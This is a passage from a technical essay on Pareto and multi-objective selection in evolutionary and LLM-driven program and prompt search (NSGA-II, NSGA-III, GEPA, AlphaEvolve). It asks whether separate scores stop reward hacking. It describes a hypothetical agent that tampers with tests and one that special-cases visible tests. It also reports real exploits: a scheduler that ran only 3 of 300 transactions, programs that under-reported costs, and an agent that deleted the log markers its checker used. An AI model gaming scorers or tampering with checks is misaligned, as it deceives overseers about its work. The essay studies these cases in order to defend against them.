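A given rival beats E on all $k$ scores with probability $1/2^k$, a given pair of rivals both do so with probability $1/3^k$, and all three do so with probability $1/4^k$. So E reaches the front 72% of the time with three noise scores and 92% of the time with five. Adding an irrelevant or badly measured objective to a Pareto comparison is harmful because it keeps weak candidates on the front as effectively as a meaningful objective does.

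### Correlated and conflicting objectives

The figures so far apply when scores on different objectives are independent, but real scores are often related. Suppose $x$ has beaten $y$ on one objective. If the next objective is positively correlated with the first, $x$ will probably win again, which makes dominance more likely. If the two objectives conflict, $x$ will probably lose the next comparison, and then neither candidate will dominate.

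For two objectives whose scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If two objectives have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that one of two randomly chosen candidates dominates the other is about 80%, and it falls to about 20% if the correlation is −0.8. Two perfectly correlated objectives act as one, so the better candidate always dominates. If the objectives are perfectly opposed, no candidate dominates another, and all of them are on the Pareto front. With three objectives, the chance is about 69% if each pair has a correlation of 0.8, compared with 25% if they are independent.

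Allmendinger and colleagues noticed this effect when their formula for random pairs fitted their artificial problems well but not exactly. They traced the gap to small chance correlations between the objectives. In *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization*, Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026) varied the correlation deliberately. They generated 3,300 problems with two to four objectives and 18 yes-or-no choices, and checked all 262,144 solutions to each one. The number of Pareto-optimal solutions rose with the number of objectives and fell as the correlation increased.

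In a long list of objectives, some pairs or groups can conflict strongly, but not all pairs can do so at once. If every pair among $m$ objectives has the same correlation, that correlation must be at least $-1/(m-1)$. Three objectives, for example, can't all have a correlation of −0.8 with one another, because two objectives that both conflict strongly with a third tend to agree with each other.

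Correlation between objectives also affects whether a search can make progress in small steps. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts Pareto local optima, which are solutions that no single change can improve into a dominating solution. A search that accepts only dominating changes would stop at any of them. In one setting with two objectives and 18 choices, the number of local optima fell from 82,093 to 672 as the correlation rose from −0.9 to 0.9. With many conflicting objectives, nearly every solution was a local optimum.

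*Effects of the Existence of Highly Correlated Objectives* (Ishibuchi, Hitotsuyanagi and colleagues, 2011) tested how adding objectives affects NSGA-II. The task was to choose which of 500 items to pack without exceeding two limits, and each objective assigned its own profits to the items. The experiment started with two objectives, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Adding two more with random profits left NSGA-II much farther from the best solutions on the original pair. Adding two near-copies of the first objective instead, $f_1 + 0.01f_2$ and $f_1 - 0.01f_2$, did almost no harm to its results.

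The near-copies have little effect because they rarely change a comparison. If one packing beats another on both $f_1$ and $f_2$, it also wins on $f_1 + 0.01f_2$. It wins on $f_1 - 0.01f_2$ too, unless its lead on $f_1$ is less than a hundredth of its lead on $f_2$. Pareto selection therefore weakens with the number of substantially different objectives, not the total number.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas wanted the measures to be somewhat uncorrelated, but uncorrelated measures fill the Pareto front faster than correlated ones, which complicates the case for separate scores. Correlated measures preserve selection pressure, but their correlation may come from a shared weakness, such as a single judge marking every answer. In that case, the measures give no protection against exploits of that judge. Designers can't tell from a correlation figure alone whether the measures share a weakness.

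### How NSGA-II chooses when nothing dominates

NSGA-II's second rule, which chooses among candidates on the same front by how far they are from their neighbours, uses a measure called crowding distance. A round of selection works as follows:

1. NSGA-II starts a round with $N$ candidates, creates $N$ new ones from them, and puts all $2N$ into one pool.
2. It finds the Pareto front of the pool. It then sets those candidates aside and finds the front of the remainder, and so on, until every candidate belongs to a numbered front.
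3. It keeps whole fronts, in order, for as long as they fit into $N$ places.
4. When a front doesn't fit, it calculates the crowding distance of every candidate in that front.
5. It fills the remaining places with the candidates that have the largest crowding distances, and breaks ties at random.

To calculate crowding distance, the algorithm takes one objective at a time and lines up the front's members by their scores. The two candidates at the ends of the line get an infinite value. For each of the others, it takes the gap between the neighbour above and the neighbour below, and divides this by the full range of scores on that objective. It then adds up the results:

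$$\text{crowding distance of } x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i(\text{neighbour above}) - s_i(\text{neighbour below})}{s_i(\text{highest}) - s_i(\text{lowest})}.$$

One infinite value makes the sum infinite. With ten objectives, up to 20 candidates can have an infinite sum, and all of them are selected if there are enough places. In a population of 100, a fifth of the places could go to candidates because they are best or worst on one objective.

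Suppose only four of the five agents can be kept. C has the highest accuracy and the lowest safety, B has the highest economy, and E has the highest brevity, so all three have infinite crowding distance. A and D tie for the highest safety score, but only one of them can be placed last when the agents are sorted by safety. NSGA-II gives that one an infinite crowding distance and discards the other. It therefore always keeps the agent that tampers with the tests and drops one of the two best all-round coders.

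Wagner, Beume and Naujoks (2007), in *Pareto-, Aggregation-, and Indicator-Based Methods in Many-Objective Optimization*, also found that NSGA-II did worse as objectives were added, using a standard test problem where the true front is known. They ran it 20 times for each number of objectives, with a population of 100 and 30,000 evaluations per run. The average distance between its final solutions and the true front was 0.06 with three objectives, 1.7 with four, 300 with five and 394 with six.

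With five and six objectives, the population moved away from the true front in the early rounds. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the preference for distant solutions, especially those that are nearly perfect on one or more objectives. Such solutions stay on the population's front however bad they are on the others, and the search can't get rid of them. They closely resemble dominance-resistant solutions, and an agent like C would have the same advantage.

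The researchers checked this explanation by giving the end candidates a crowding distance of zero instead of infinity, so that NSGA-II discarded them first. On the six-objective problem, the modified version got much closer to the true front during the first 100,000 evaluations but didn't reach it. Of the changes to NSGA-II described here, this one is the most relevant to trade-off exploits. However, it would also discard an honest specialist with the highest score on an objective, because that specialist would be an end candidate too.

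### Why the distance measure misleads

Crowding distance is also a poor measure of how isolated a candidate is. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, show this on the OneMinMax problem, where each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. The simplest version has two objectives, the number of zeros and the number of ones, both to be maximized. Every string is Pareto optimal because changing any digit gains a point on one objective and loses a point on the other. For four objectives, they split the string into two halves and count the zeros and ones in each.

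With a string of 400 digits, each half has 200. They consider a front with five members, here called P, Q, R, S and the balanced point:

| Objective | P | Q | R | S | Balanced point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the first half | 99 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ones in the first half | 101 | 99 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Zeros in the second half | 0 | 0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| Ones in the second half | 200 | 200 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

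P and Q are nearly the same, and so are R and S. The balanced point, which scores 100 on everything, is far from all the others. Anyone who had to drop one point while keeping the set varied would drop one of the near-duplicates.

On the first objective, the scores in order are 101, 100, 99, 0 and 0. The balanced point's neighbours are 101 and 99, so the gap is 2. The full range is 101, which gives 2/101. The calculation comes out the same on the other three objectives, so the balanced point has a crowding distance of

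$$4 \times \frac{2}{101} = \frac{8}{101} \approx 0.08.$$

Every other point gets a crowding distance of at least 99/101 from each objective, for a total of at least 3.9, and some get infinity. The balanced point has the lowest total, so NSGA-II discards it first.

The mistake comes from treating each objective separately. Q is next to the balanced point on the first objective but 100 points away from it on both the third and the fourth. The formula uses Q's closeness on the first objective but not its distance on the third and fourth. This can't happen on a two-objective front, where a higher score on one objective always means a lower score on the other, so both orderings give each candidate the same two neighbours.

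Zheng and Doerr then proved that NSGA-II can't solve OneMinMax efficiently with three objectives, or with any fixed even number from four upwards. If the population size is any fixed multiple of $M$, the number of points on the true front, the time NSGA-II needs to find the whole front grows exponentially with $M$. During that time, with overwhelming probability, its population always misses at least a fixed fraction of the front. With two objectives, NSGA-II finds the whole front quickly if the population is a few times the size of the front.

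The proof relies on few candidates having a positive crowding distance. Candidates with the same score on an objective are next to each other when sorted by that objective, and only the first and last of them have a neighbour with a different score. The others get zero crowding distance from that objective. So the number of candidates with a positive crowding distance is at most twice the number of possible scores, summed over the objectives.

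With four objectives and a string of 40 digits, each objective has 21 possible scores, so at most 168 candidates can have a positive crowding distance. The front has $21 \times 21 = 441$ points. Zheng and Doerr's smallest experiment had a population of 1,764 and a pool of 3,528, so at least 3,360 candidates in the pool had a crowding distance of zero, and NSGA-II chose among them at random. With so many random removals in every round, it kept losing points it had already found.

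NSGA-II ran for 1,000 rounds at each of four population sizes, up to 112,896. Coverage rose at first, then levelled off, and never reached all 441 points of the Pareto front. A much simpler algorithm, which keeps one candidate for every undominated list of scores, found the whole front after about 88,000 evaluations on average, about a twentieth of what NSGA-II used in its smallest run.

The theorem is about covering a front and doesn't show whether the algorithm rejects exploits, because every solution of OneMinMax is Pareto optimal and there are no bad candidates to reject. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca, 2024) partly addresses this limitation by proving a similar result for a problem with four or more objectives on which most solutions are not Pareto optimal. NSGA-II's population fills up with copies of the optimal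 solutions it has found before it finds the rest, and selection again depends on crowding distance. But the paper still measures success by how much of the true front the population contains.

### Repairs and what they do about exploits

Since the failure comes from the second rule, researchers have tried replacing it while keeping the sorting by dominance. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) measures distance across all objectives together. For each objective, its method ranks the candidates by score and finds each candidate's distance, across all objectives, to the nearest candidate ranked above it. In the five-point example, the balanced point's value rises from 0.08 to 8, which puts it ahead of every other point that isn't first on at least one objective.

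With this change, NSGA-II covers the front of OneMinMax and three other standard problems in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives, so the time no longer grows exponentially with the length of the string. The new rule still gives an infinite value to the highest scorer on an objective, but no longer to the lowest. Agent C would no longer get an infinite value for being the least safe, but its place would be just as secure because it would still get one for being the most accurate.

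In *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule* (2024, published at a 2025 conference), Doerr, Ivan and Krejca make a smaller change. They keep the original crowding distance but no longer break ties purely at random. Among candidates with the same crowding distance, their rule divides the surviving places as evenly as possible between the different lists of scores. If 90 tied candidates are identical and ten have rarer scores, the rarer ones are much more likely to survive. This change is also enough for polynomial running times with three or more objectives. But a newly discovered exploit often produces an unusual list of scores, so the rule makes it more likely to survive too.

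The best-known replacement is NSGA-III, which Deb and Jain introduced in 2014. It doesn't use crowding distance. Instead, it spreads a set of reference points evenly over the possible ways of balancing the objectives:

$$\left(\frac{a_1}{p}, \dots, \frac{a_m}{p}\right), \qquad a_1 + \dots + a_m = p,$$

where each $a_i$ is a whole number from 0 to $p$. With three objectives and $p = 4$, there are 15 reference points. With ten objectives there are 715.

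NSGA-III puts all the objectives on a common scale, draws a line from the origin through each reference point, and assigns every candidate to the nearest line. Then it repeatedly finds the reference point with the fewest survivors so far and, from the candidates assigned to that point's line, keeps the one closest to the point. It skips reference points that have no candidates left and stops when all the places are full. The survivors therefore cover many different balances between the objectives, and no large group of similar candidates can crowd out the rest.

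Opris (2026), in *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on the running time of NSGA-III for two-objective OneMinMax. For a string of length $n$ and a population size $\mu$ within a certain range, NSGA-III needs about $n^2 \log n / \mu$ rounds. NSGA-II needs at least about $n \log n$ rounds, so NSGA-III is faster by a factor of $\mu/n$, even though NSGA-II handles this problem well. Opris also improved the upper bound for larger numbers of objectives.

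A second paper, *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026), covers a harder problem in which the search must change several digits at once to reach the ends of the front. Opris gives running times on this problem for any even number of objectives and proves that NSGA-III is faster over a wide range of settings when it also combines digits from two parents.

These guarantees need a population at least as large as the Pareto front, which grows quickly as objectives are added. For OneMinMax with 40 digits, the front has 441 points with four objectives, 14,641 with eight and 59,049 with ten. Populations of that size are practical when each candidate is a short string, but not when each is an AI agent that takes minutes or hours to evaluate.

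All these running times measure how long it takes to cover the front. The problems have no gap between the scores and true quality, so they contain no exploits to reject. If an exploit is on the front, a method that reliably covers the front will keep it, whereas the original NSGA-II might have lost it by chance. C would probably be the only agent near the reference line for high accuracy and low safety, so NSGA-III would pick it early. Better coverage also keeps honest agents, including A once a brevity score has put it back on the front.

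Reference points give designers one way to counter trade-off exploits. Opris notes that users can set the points to suit their needs, so a team could leave out every point that combines high accuracy with very low safety. C would then have to compete for a line that suited honest agents better. As with separate exchange rates, the team must know in advance which combinations are suspicious, and C's safety score must reflect the tampering.

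Corne and Knowles favour a repair that ranks the members of a front instead of spreading them out. They compared several ranking methods on problems with five to 20 objectives and various correlations, and simple versions of average ranking usually did best. Average ranking adds up each candidate's places on all the objectives and ranks the one with the lowest total first. For example, a candidate that comes second, second and fifth has a total of 9.

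With the four scores in the table above, A and D each have a total of 8, B has 13, and C and E each have 14. If one agent had to be removed, average ranking would discard C or E, while NSGA-II would discard A or D. Average ranking therefore works against both the tampering agent and the weak one that reached the front through brevity alone.

But average ranking uses only the order of the scores. C comes last on safety with a score of 20 and would also come last with 79, so a dangerous failure lowers its rank no more than a slight one. The special-casing agent also still does as well as the honest one. Without the brevity score, D dominates A, and a candidate that dominates another always has the lower total, in this case 5 against 6.

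## Pareto selection in program and prompt search by language models

NSGA-II and similar algorithms change candidates at random and rely on selection to keep the few changes that help. In newer systems, a language model writes each new candidate, given earlier ones and their scores. The candidates can be programs, prompts or entire agents. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes one of the best-known systems, built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies an evaluation function that returns one or more named scores. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, asks a language model for changes, runs the new program and stores it in a database from which it later picks programs to modify. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

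A language model can make improvements that random changes would miss. In Ikeda's three-objective example, random changes had no chance of improving the point (8, 40), but a model that could read the formulas would set $y$ to 0 and leave $x$ alone. The same ability helps it find exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that one program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

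### How GEPA chooses parents

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, apply Pareto selection to prompts. Their system, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, treats each validation task as a separate objective, so a candidate has as many scores as there are tasks. It works as follows:

1. GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and scores the original prompts on every validation task.
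2. It picks a parent from the pool of candidates.
3. It runs the parent on a few feedback tasks and records the reasoning, tool calls, scores and error messages.
4. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the parent's prompts.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the average score has improved, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation task.
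6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

To pick a parent, GEPA finds the top scorers on each validation task, including ties. It drops any of these that another candidate dominates, then draws one of the rest at random. If $f(x)$ is the number of tasks on which candidate $x$ has the top score, its chance of selection is

$$P(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_y f(y)}.$$

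Suppose GEPA applied this rule to the original three scores of the five coding agents. C, which tampers with the tests, leads on accuracy, and B leads on economy. A and D tie on safety, but D dominates A, so GEPA drops A. B, C and D then each have a one-in-three chance of becoming the parent, and both C and D use exploits. The final step is safer because GEPA returns the agent with the highest average. B averages 81, D 78 and C 58, so GEPA would return B, an honest agent, if the search ended there. If it continued, a descendant of C might keep the tampering and find a way to avoid the safety penalty.

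This rule is stricter than ordinary Pareto selection because a candidate must have the top score, alone or tied, on at least one objective. For example, an honest agent G might score 90 for accuracy, 84 for economy and 89 for safety. No other agent dominates G, and its average of about 88 is the highest. But G doesn't have the top score on any objective, so GEPA would never use it as a parent, even though it would return G at the end. This can't happen when every task is pass or fail, because a candidate that passes a task always has or shares the top score on it.

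How often GEPA selects a candidate that exploits the scoring function depends heavily on how many tasks the exploit works on. A candidate whose exploit wins only one task out of 50 will rarely become a parent. If the exploit works on all 50, the candidate gets the top score on each and dominates every rival that doesn't do the same. GEPA would then choose it every time, as would a search that always picks the candidate with the best average score.

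GEPA has some protection against special-casing. The model that rewrites the prompts sees detailed feedback only from the feedback set, so memorizing the answer to one of those tasks won't raise a candidate's validation scores. Agrawal and colleagues also describe using GEPA to solve a fixed list of coding problems, but this removes the protection because the feedback and validation sets contain the same problems.

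### Pareto selection compared with always choosing the best

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by changing it while keeping the rest of the system fixed. One alternative always used the candidate with the best average score as the parent. Another, beam search, kept the best four candidates. All the searches used Qwen3 8B, a small, openly available model.

| Task | Original prompts | Always the best | Best four | GEPA |
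|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 58.33 | 57.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 30.44 | 36.39 | 38.61 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 45.33 | 41.00 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.82 | 85.45 | 81.08 | 91.85 |
| Average | 48.84 | 54.89 | 53.95 | 61.28 |

GEPA gained 12.44 points on average, compared with 6.05 when the search always chose the best candidate and 5.11 when it kept the best four. In the paper's plotted example, the search that always chose the best candidate found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget trying unsuccessfully to refine it.

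These scores come from separate test questions, so they are evidence of real improvement and not just of higher validation scores. The IFBench result also shows ordinary overfitting. The original prompts were in the pool, so the search that always chose the best candidate must have returned prompts that did at least as well in validation, yet they did 6 points worse than the originals on the test. But the experiment didn't count exploits, and the separate scores all came from one kind of measurement applied to different tasks. It provides good evidence that Pareto selection helps a search explore, but little evidence about whether a safety score would expose cheating on accuracy.

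GEPA has done less well with a stronger model. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5.4 on banking and programming tasks, using two agent designs for each. The average success rate changed by +0.8, −0.8, +2.7 and −1.8 points. To test the idea behind GEPA's parent selection, they also took four pools of four finished agents and generated three new versions of each agent. The highest-scoring agent wasn't the best parent in any pool, which supports GEPA's practice of not relying on the top scorer. However, the selection rules they tested, including GEPA's, were worse than random at finding the best parent for banking tasks, though much better for programming.

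### Whatever is best at something survives

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends GEPA to any text that a program can score, including code, agent designs and drawings. The separate objectives can now be tasks, metrics or both. A candidate survives if it is "the best at *something*", even if its average score is poor.

Pareto selection helps when different candidates contain different useful ideas. In a search for fast graphics-processor routines, a technique that worked for one routine stayed in the pool, and the system drew on it when attempting others. Searching for solutions to several problems together worked better than separate searches with the same budget per problem, and 20 problems worked better than 10. But when the problems had little in common, adding more made the results worse. The score for packing 26 circles into a square was 2.6360 when the system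 worked on that problem alone, 2.6313 with seven packing problems and 2.5973 with 11.

The rule also protects exploits from being discarded, just as an ordinary Pareto comparison protects C. A language model makes this worse because it uses the surviving program as an example of success and can copy the exploit into a different program. When the goal is one prompt or agent for new tasks, optimize_anything returns the candidate with the best average score. When the goal is a solution to each of several problems, it returns the top scorer on each, so an exploit that worked on only one problem would be returned as the solution to that problem, however badly it did on the others.

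Agrawal and colleagues report that the size of the Pareto front doesn't limit their system, which worked well with 200 puzzle tasks. This seems to conflict with the finding that Pareto selection weakens as objectives are added. The likely explanation is that the system chooses parents in proportion to the number of tasks they lead on. With 200 tasks, many candidates will lead on at least one, but a candidate that leads on 60 is 60 times as likely to be chosen as a candidate that leads on one. This weighting restores much of the selection pressure that the dominance test loses when there are many objectives.

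### Google's advice on the number of metrics

Google Cloud's guide to multi-objective search with AlphaEvolve recommends three to five metrics, roughly as many as a human expert can grasp when reading the results. The guide warns that with too many metrics "the Pareto comparator fails" because almost every program is ahead on at least one. AlphaEvolve keeps the best program for each metric, using a form of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. The guide says that with many metrics the search spends most of its time on parent programs that are good at something trivial or noisy.

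Under GEPA's selection formula, if $k$ of $m$ metrics are pure noise and there are no ties, $k/m$ of the parent selections depend only on luck. Two noisy metrics out of five would waste 40% of the selections.

The guide also warns against treating each benchmark as its own objective and advises users who care about new tasks to consider aggregating the scores first. Passing five benchmark scores separately could lead to overfitting on some of them, while passing only their sum produced programs that did better on unseen benchmarks. GEPA, however, scored every task separately and still did better on new questions. Google gives no figures for its finding, so it is hard to tell what explains the difference, but the circle-packing results suggest that it matters how much the tasks have in common.

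A second page of advice from Google Cloud, on scoring, is more favourable to extra metrics. It says that secondary metrics help AlphaEvolve search even when the user has only one goal, and that the language model can use the separate scores to reason about trade-offs. The same page suggests starting with a single objective, which is easier to debug, and warns that a badly weighted secondary score causes reward hacking. Its example is a program that plays a game, with the score

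$$\text{matches won} + w \times \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}.$$

The points distinguish a narrow defeat from a heavy one, so the search has something to improve before it wins any matches. If $w$ is below 1, an extra win counts for more than any number of points. If $w$ were 5, a program that lost every match but took 90% of the points would score 4.5, while one that won one match and took half the points would score 3.5. The search would then favour collecting points over winning, as the boat-racing agent did.

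The claim about secondary metrics probably comes from Novikov and colleagues. They write that optimizing several metrics often improves results on the one that matters. They suggest that programs that score well on different metrics tend to have different structures, and that showing the language model a mixture may lead it to more varied ideas. This is plausible and fits GEPA's results, but they give no numbers for it. Their experiments removed other parts of the system, such as evolution, the context in the prompt and the larger language model, but never compared one metric with several.

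The evidence is better for showing separate scores to the language model. In one of the optimize_anything experiments, Agrawal and colleagues gave the system either an overall score alone or that score plus its components. With the components, it reached a validation score of 0.80 in about 100 runs instead of about 600, and its final test score was 86.32 instead of 82.5.

The two pieces of advice are easier to reconcile if some scores appear in the prompt but don't decide which programs survive. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes such a system, in which each program has a single fitness value but the prompt also contains other metrics. A noisy metric in the prompt might mislead the model, but it wouldn't give a weak program a permanent place in the pool.

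### Exploits found in these searches

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of exploits. It examines 600 search runs across five tasks and three search methods, all of which ranked programs by one combined score. In a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the best program scored five times as much as the comparison programs because it scheduled only three transactions and the scorer didn't check for the other 297.

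Selection then spread the exploit. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. Only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with a program that used the exploit, but choosing the best result across all the runs would have meant choosing one of those three.

Measuring coverage, the share of transactions that a program schedules, would have exposed the exploit, but adding coverage as a second Pareto objective would not have removed it. The exploit scored 21,277 with 1% coverage, while the best legitimate programs scored about 4,400 with full coverage, so neither would have dominated the other. Under GEPA's rule, the exploit would have led on score and the legitimate program on coverage, making them equally likely to become parents. Requiring 100% coverage would have excluded the exploit.

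Oved and colleagues found that a minimum of this kind worked on another task, assigning requests to language-model servers. In 22 of the 120 runs, the highest-scoring program failed a check on the share of requests it served, which in one case was only 2%. The check removed all 22 programs. The audit found no exploits in the two mathematical tasks, whose scorers validated the whole output.

A fifth task asked for a cheap way to send data between cloud providers. Two of the 113 winning programs that the researchers could rerun delivered all the data but understated the cost, which the simulator calculated from figures that the program supplied. In a Pareto comparison on cost and coverage, these two would have dominated programs that reported their cost accurately, because they had full coverage and a falsely low cost. The researchers caught them only by comparing the submitted figures with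 the real network.

Other searches have produced similar exploits:

- *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program for balancing work among the "experts" of a language model, which are parts that each handle some of the input. It achieved a good balance by giving 97% of them zero weight.
- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search for rules about which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. The evaluator never checked that a program kept to its memory budget, and the search exploited this.
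- *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. In one experiment, the goal was to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools that it hadn't used. One version scored highly after it removed the log markers that the checking program needed to detect false claims.

In the memory experiment, a search found a legitimate program at iteration 1073 but by iteration 1264 had replaced it with one that scored high by using an exploit. Keeping the best program on each of several measures might have saved the legitimate program, but only if that program scored best on one of them. The program with the exploit would also have stayed in the pool.

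The agent that removed its log markers is a harder case for separate scores because it tampered with the check itself. If the rate of false claims had been a second objective alongside coding ability, removing the markers would have improved that score and might have left the coding score unchanged. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and found this kind of exploit was more common when the agent could see them. This is a reason to be cautious about giving a model detailed feedback, since the model may use it to learn how the check operates rather than how to fix its work.

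The most direct remedies restrict or inspect the programs instead of adding scores. *Let the Barbarians In* found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could change only marked parts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second agent to inspect each program's code, and bars any program that it flags from becoming a parent. If the inspector recognizes an exploit, this stops it from spreading even when the program has the best score on every objective. AlphaEvolve's users had an agent that reviewed their evaluation functions for common loopholes before the search began, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that reward hacks were still common.

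A stricter rule for admitting new candidates can also discard good ones. Wang and colleagues replayed 16 searches with a rule that rejected agents whose performance fell too far on tasks the current agent could already do. The stricter rule kept the best candidate in only six searches, compared with 15 under the original rules.

### One objective compared with several

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) is the closest test of adding objectives. It compares two searches for harnesses, the code around a language model that builds its prompts and processes its answers. One search scored harnesses only on accuracy, and the other scored them on accuracy, safety and the number of tokens (pieces of text) used. The search with three objectives did better on all the main measures. Average accuracy was 0.539 instead of 0.478, and safety was 0.781 instead of 0.569.

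The safety score was the average of two rates, refusing unsafe requests and helping with harmless ones. A harness that refused everything would score 0.5, and the accuracy-only search did little better. This is a good example of building protection against gaming into a single measure, because refusing everything, the most obvious way to game a refusal score, gains nothing.

But Mukherjee and Tanjim didn't test Pareto selection. Their search ranked harnesses by a weighted sum in which one point of accuracy counted as much as one point of safety or 1,000 tokens. The language model could see the three scores separately, as in ShinkaEvolve. It also received written safety instructions, and without them safety fell to 0.716. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a search is more likely to produce safe harnesses if safety counts towards the result, but it doesn't show whether the extra scores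 reduced exploits of the accuracy score.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve's Pareto search with two objectives, how well a program predicted players' choices in a game and how simple the program was. The researchers found that including simplicity made the programs easier to interpret. They chose the final program only by its cross-validated predictive accuracy, so simplicity guided the search but was not a criterion in the final choice. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on a single combined score for circuit designs learned to repeat earlier circuits.

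No published study appears to have compared the number of exploits found by the same program or prompt search with one objective and with several under Pareto selection. The transaction-scheduling task would suit such an experiment because the known exploit can be identified from coverage alone. Researchers could give three groups of searches the same budget and either ignore coverage, treat it as a second Pareto objective, or require every program to schedule all 300 transactions. Under the rules of Pareto dominance, the second group should keep any program that schedules only three transactions but has the highest score, while the third group should reject it.

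## Combining scores with weights, worst cases and minimum thresholds

A Pareto comparison often leaves several candidates on the front, and a team that can release only one of them needs another rule. Most of the common rules are scalarizations, which turn several scores into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s_i(x),$$

in which designers choose a weight $w_i$ for each objective. The lowest-score rule judges a candidate by its worst score, $\min_i s_i(x)$. The Chebyshev rule, also spelled Tchebycheff, starts from a reference point $z$, usually the best score on each objective. It picks the candidate with the smallest value of

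$$\max_i \; w_i\,\bigl(z_i - s_i(x)\bigr),$$

which is the candidate's largest weighted shortfall from that point. A threshold rule rejects any candidate below a minimum score on one objective and then ranks the rest on another.

The table applies these rules to the five coding agents. The Chebyshev row gives every objective a weight of 1 and uses the best score on each (99, 85 and 90) as the reference point, so lower numbers are better in that row.

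| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 230 | 243 | 174 | 235 | 200 | B |
| Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 65.5 | C |
| Lowest score | 60 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 55 | B |
| Chebyshev | 25 | 29 | 70 | 25 | 34 | A and D tie |
| Safety of at least 70, then accuracy | 80 | 70 | rejected | 85 | 65 | D |

D, which special-cases the visible tests, never does worse than A. The same holds for any rule in which a higher score can't count against a candidate, because D's scores are the same as A's except for five more points of accuracy. A and D tie under the lowest-score and Chebyshev rules, which ignore those five points because economy is both agents' weakest objective.

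### Weights as prices

Weights determine how many points on one objective make up for a point on another. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 each for safety and economy, one point of accuracy counts as much as eight points of safety or economy. C, the agent that tampers with the tests, scores 14 points higher than D on accuracy and 75 points lower on safety and economy combined. Its accuracy lead offsets 112 points on the other two objectives, so C wins. With equal weights, the lead offsets only 14 points, and C comes last.

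An exploit that gains $g$ points on objective $i$ and loses $\ell$ points on objective $j$ raises the weighted sum whenever $w_i g > w_j \ell$. Designers choose the weights before they know how much an exploit will gain. To rank the database-scheduling exploit that Oved and colleagues found below the legitimate programs, a weighted sum of score and coverage would have had to count each percentage point of coverage as more than about 170 points of score. Few people would have picked that weight before seeing the exploit.

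Suppose accuracy has weight $w$ and the other two objectives share the rest equally. B wins when $w$ is below about 0.43, D wins between 0.43 and 0.73, and C wins above 0.73. Without D in the pool, A would win between 0.53 and 0.66. Special-casing gained D five points, which more than doubles the range of weights for which an agent with A's abilities comes first.

Changing the units of a score changes how much it counts toward the total. If the team recorded safety from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 and kept the weights equal, B would total 155.9, C 154.2, D 145.9 and A 140.9. C would move from last place to second. If the team did the same to economy, C would win with 99.75.

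Dividing each score by its range in the pool puts the scores on a common scale, but the range depends on which candidates are present. The safety scores run from 80 to 90 without C and from 20 to 90 with it, so including C makes each point of safety worth a seventh as much. A single very unsafe agent would therefore make safety count for less in every comparison between the other agents.

### Parts of the front that weighted sums miss

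*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that a weighted sum always picks a candidate on the Pareto front if all the weights are positive. The converse holds only for convex problems, because in other problems some candidates on the front can't win under any weights.

If three agents score (90, 20), (50, 50) and (20, 90) for accuracy and safety, none dominates another. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced agent gets a weighted sum of 50, while the better of the other two gets at least 55. The balanced agent can't win because it lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line that joins the other two. A front with such a dent is called non-convex.

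When a front curves inwards along its whole length, a weighted sum can only select one of the two ends. *SURF* (2026) tried evenly spaced weights on two such curves, one of them a quarter circle. Weighted sums found only the two end points on each curve, while the Chebyshev rule found 16 distinct points. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns against weighted sums for this reason when the shape of the front is unknown. Favouring the ends is also a problem for preventing cheating, because a trade-off exploit usually has one very high score and one very low one, which puts it near an end.

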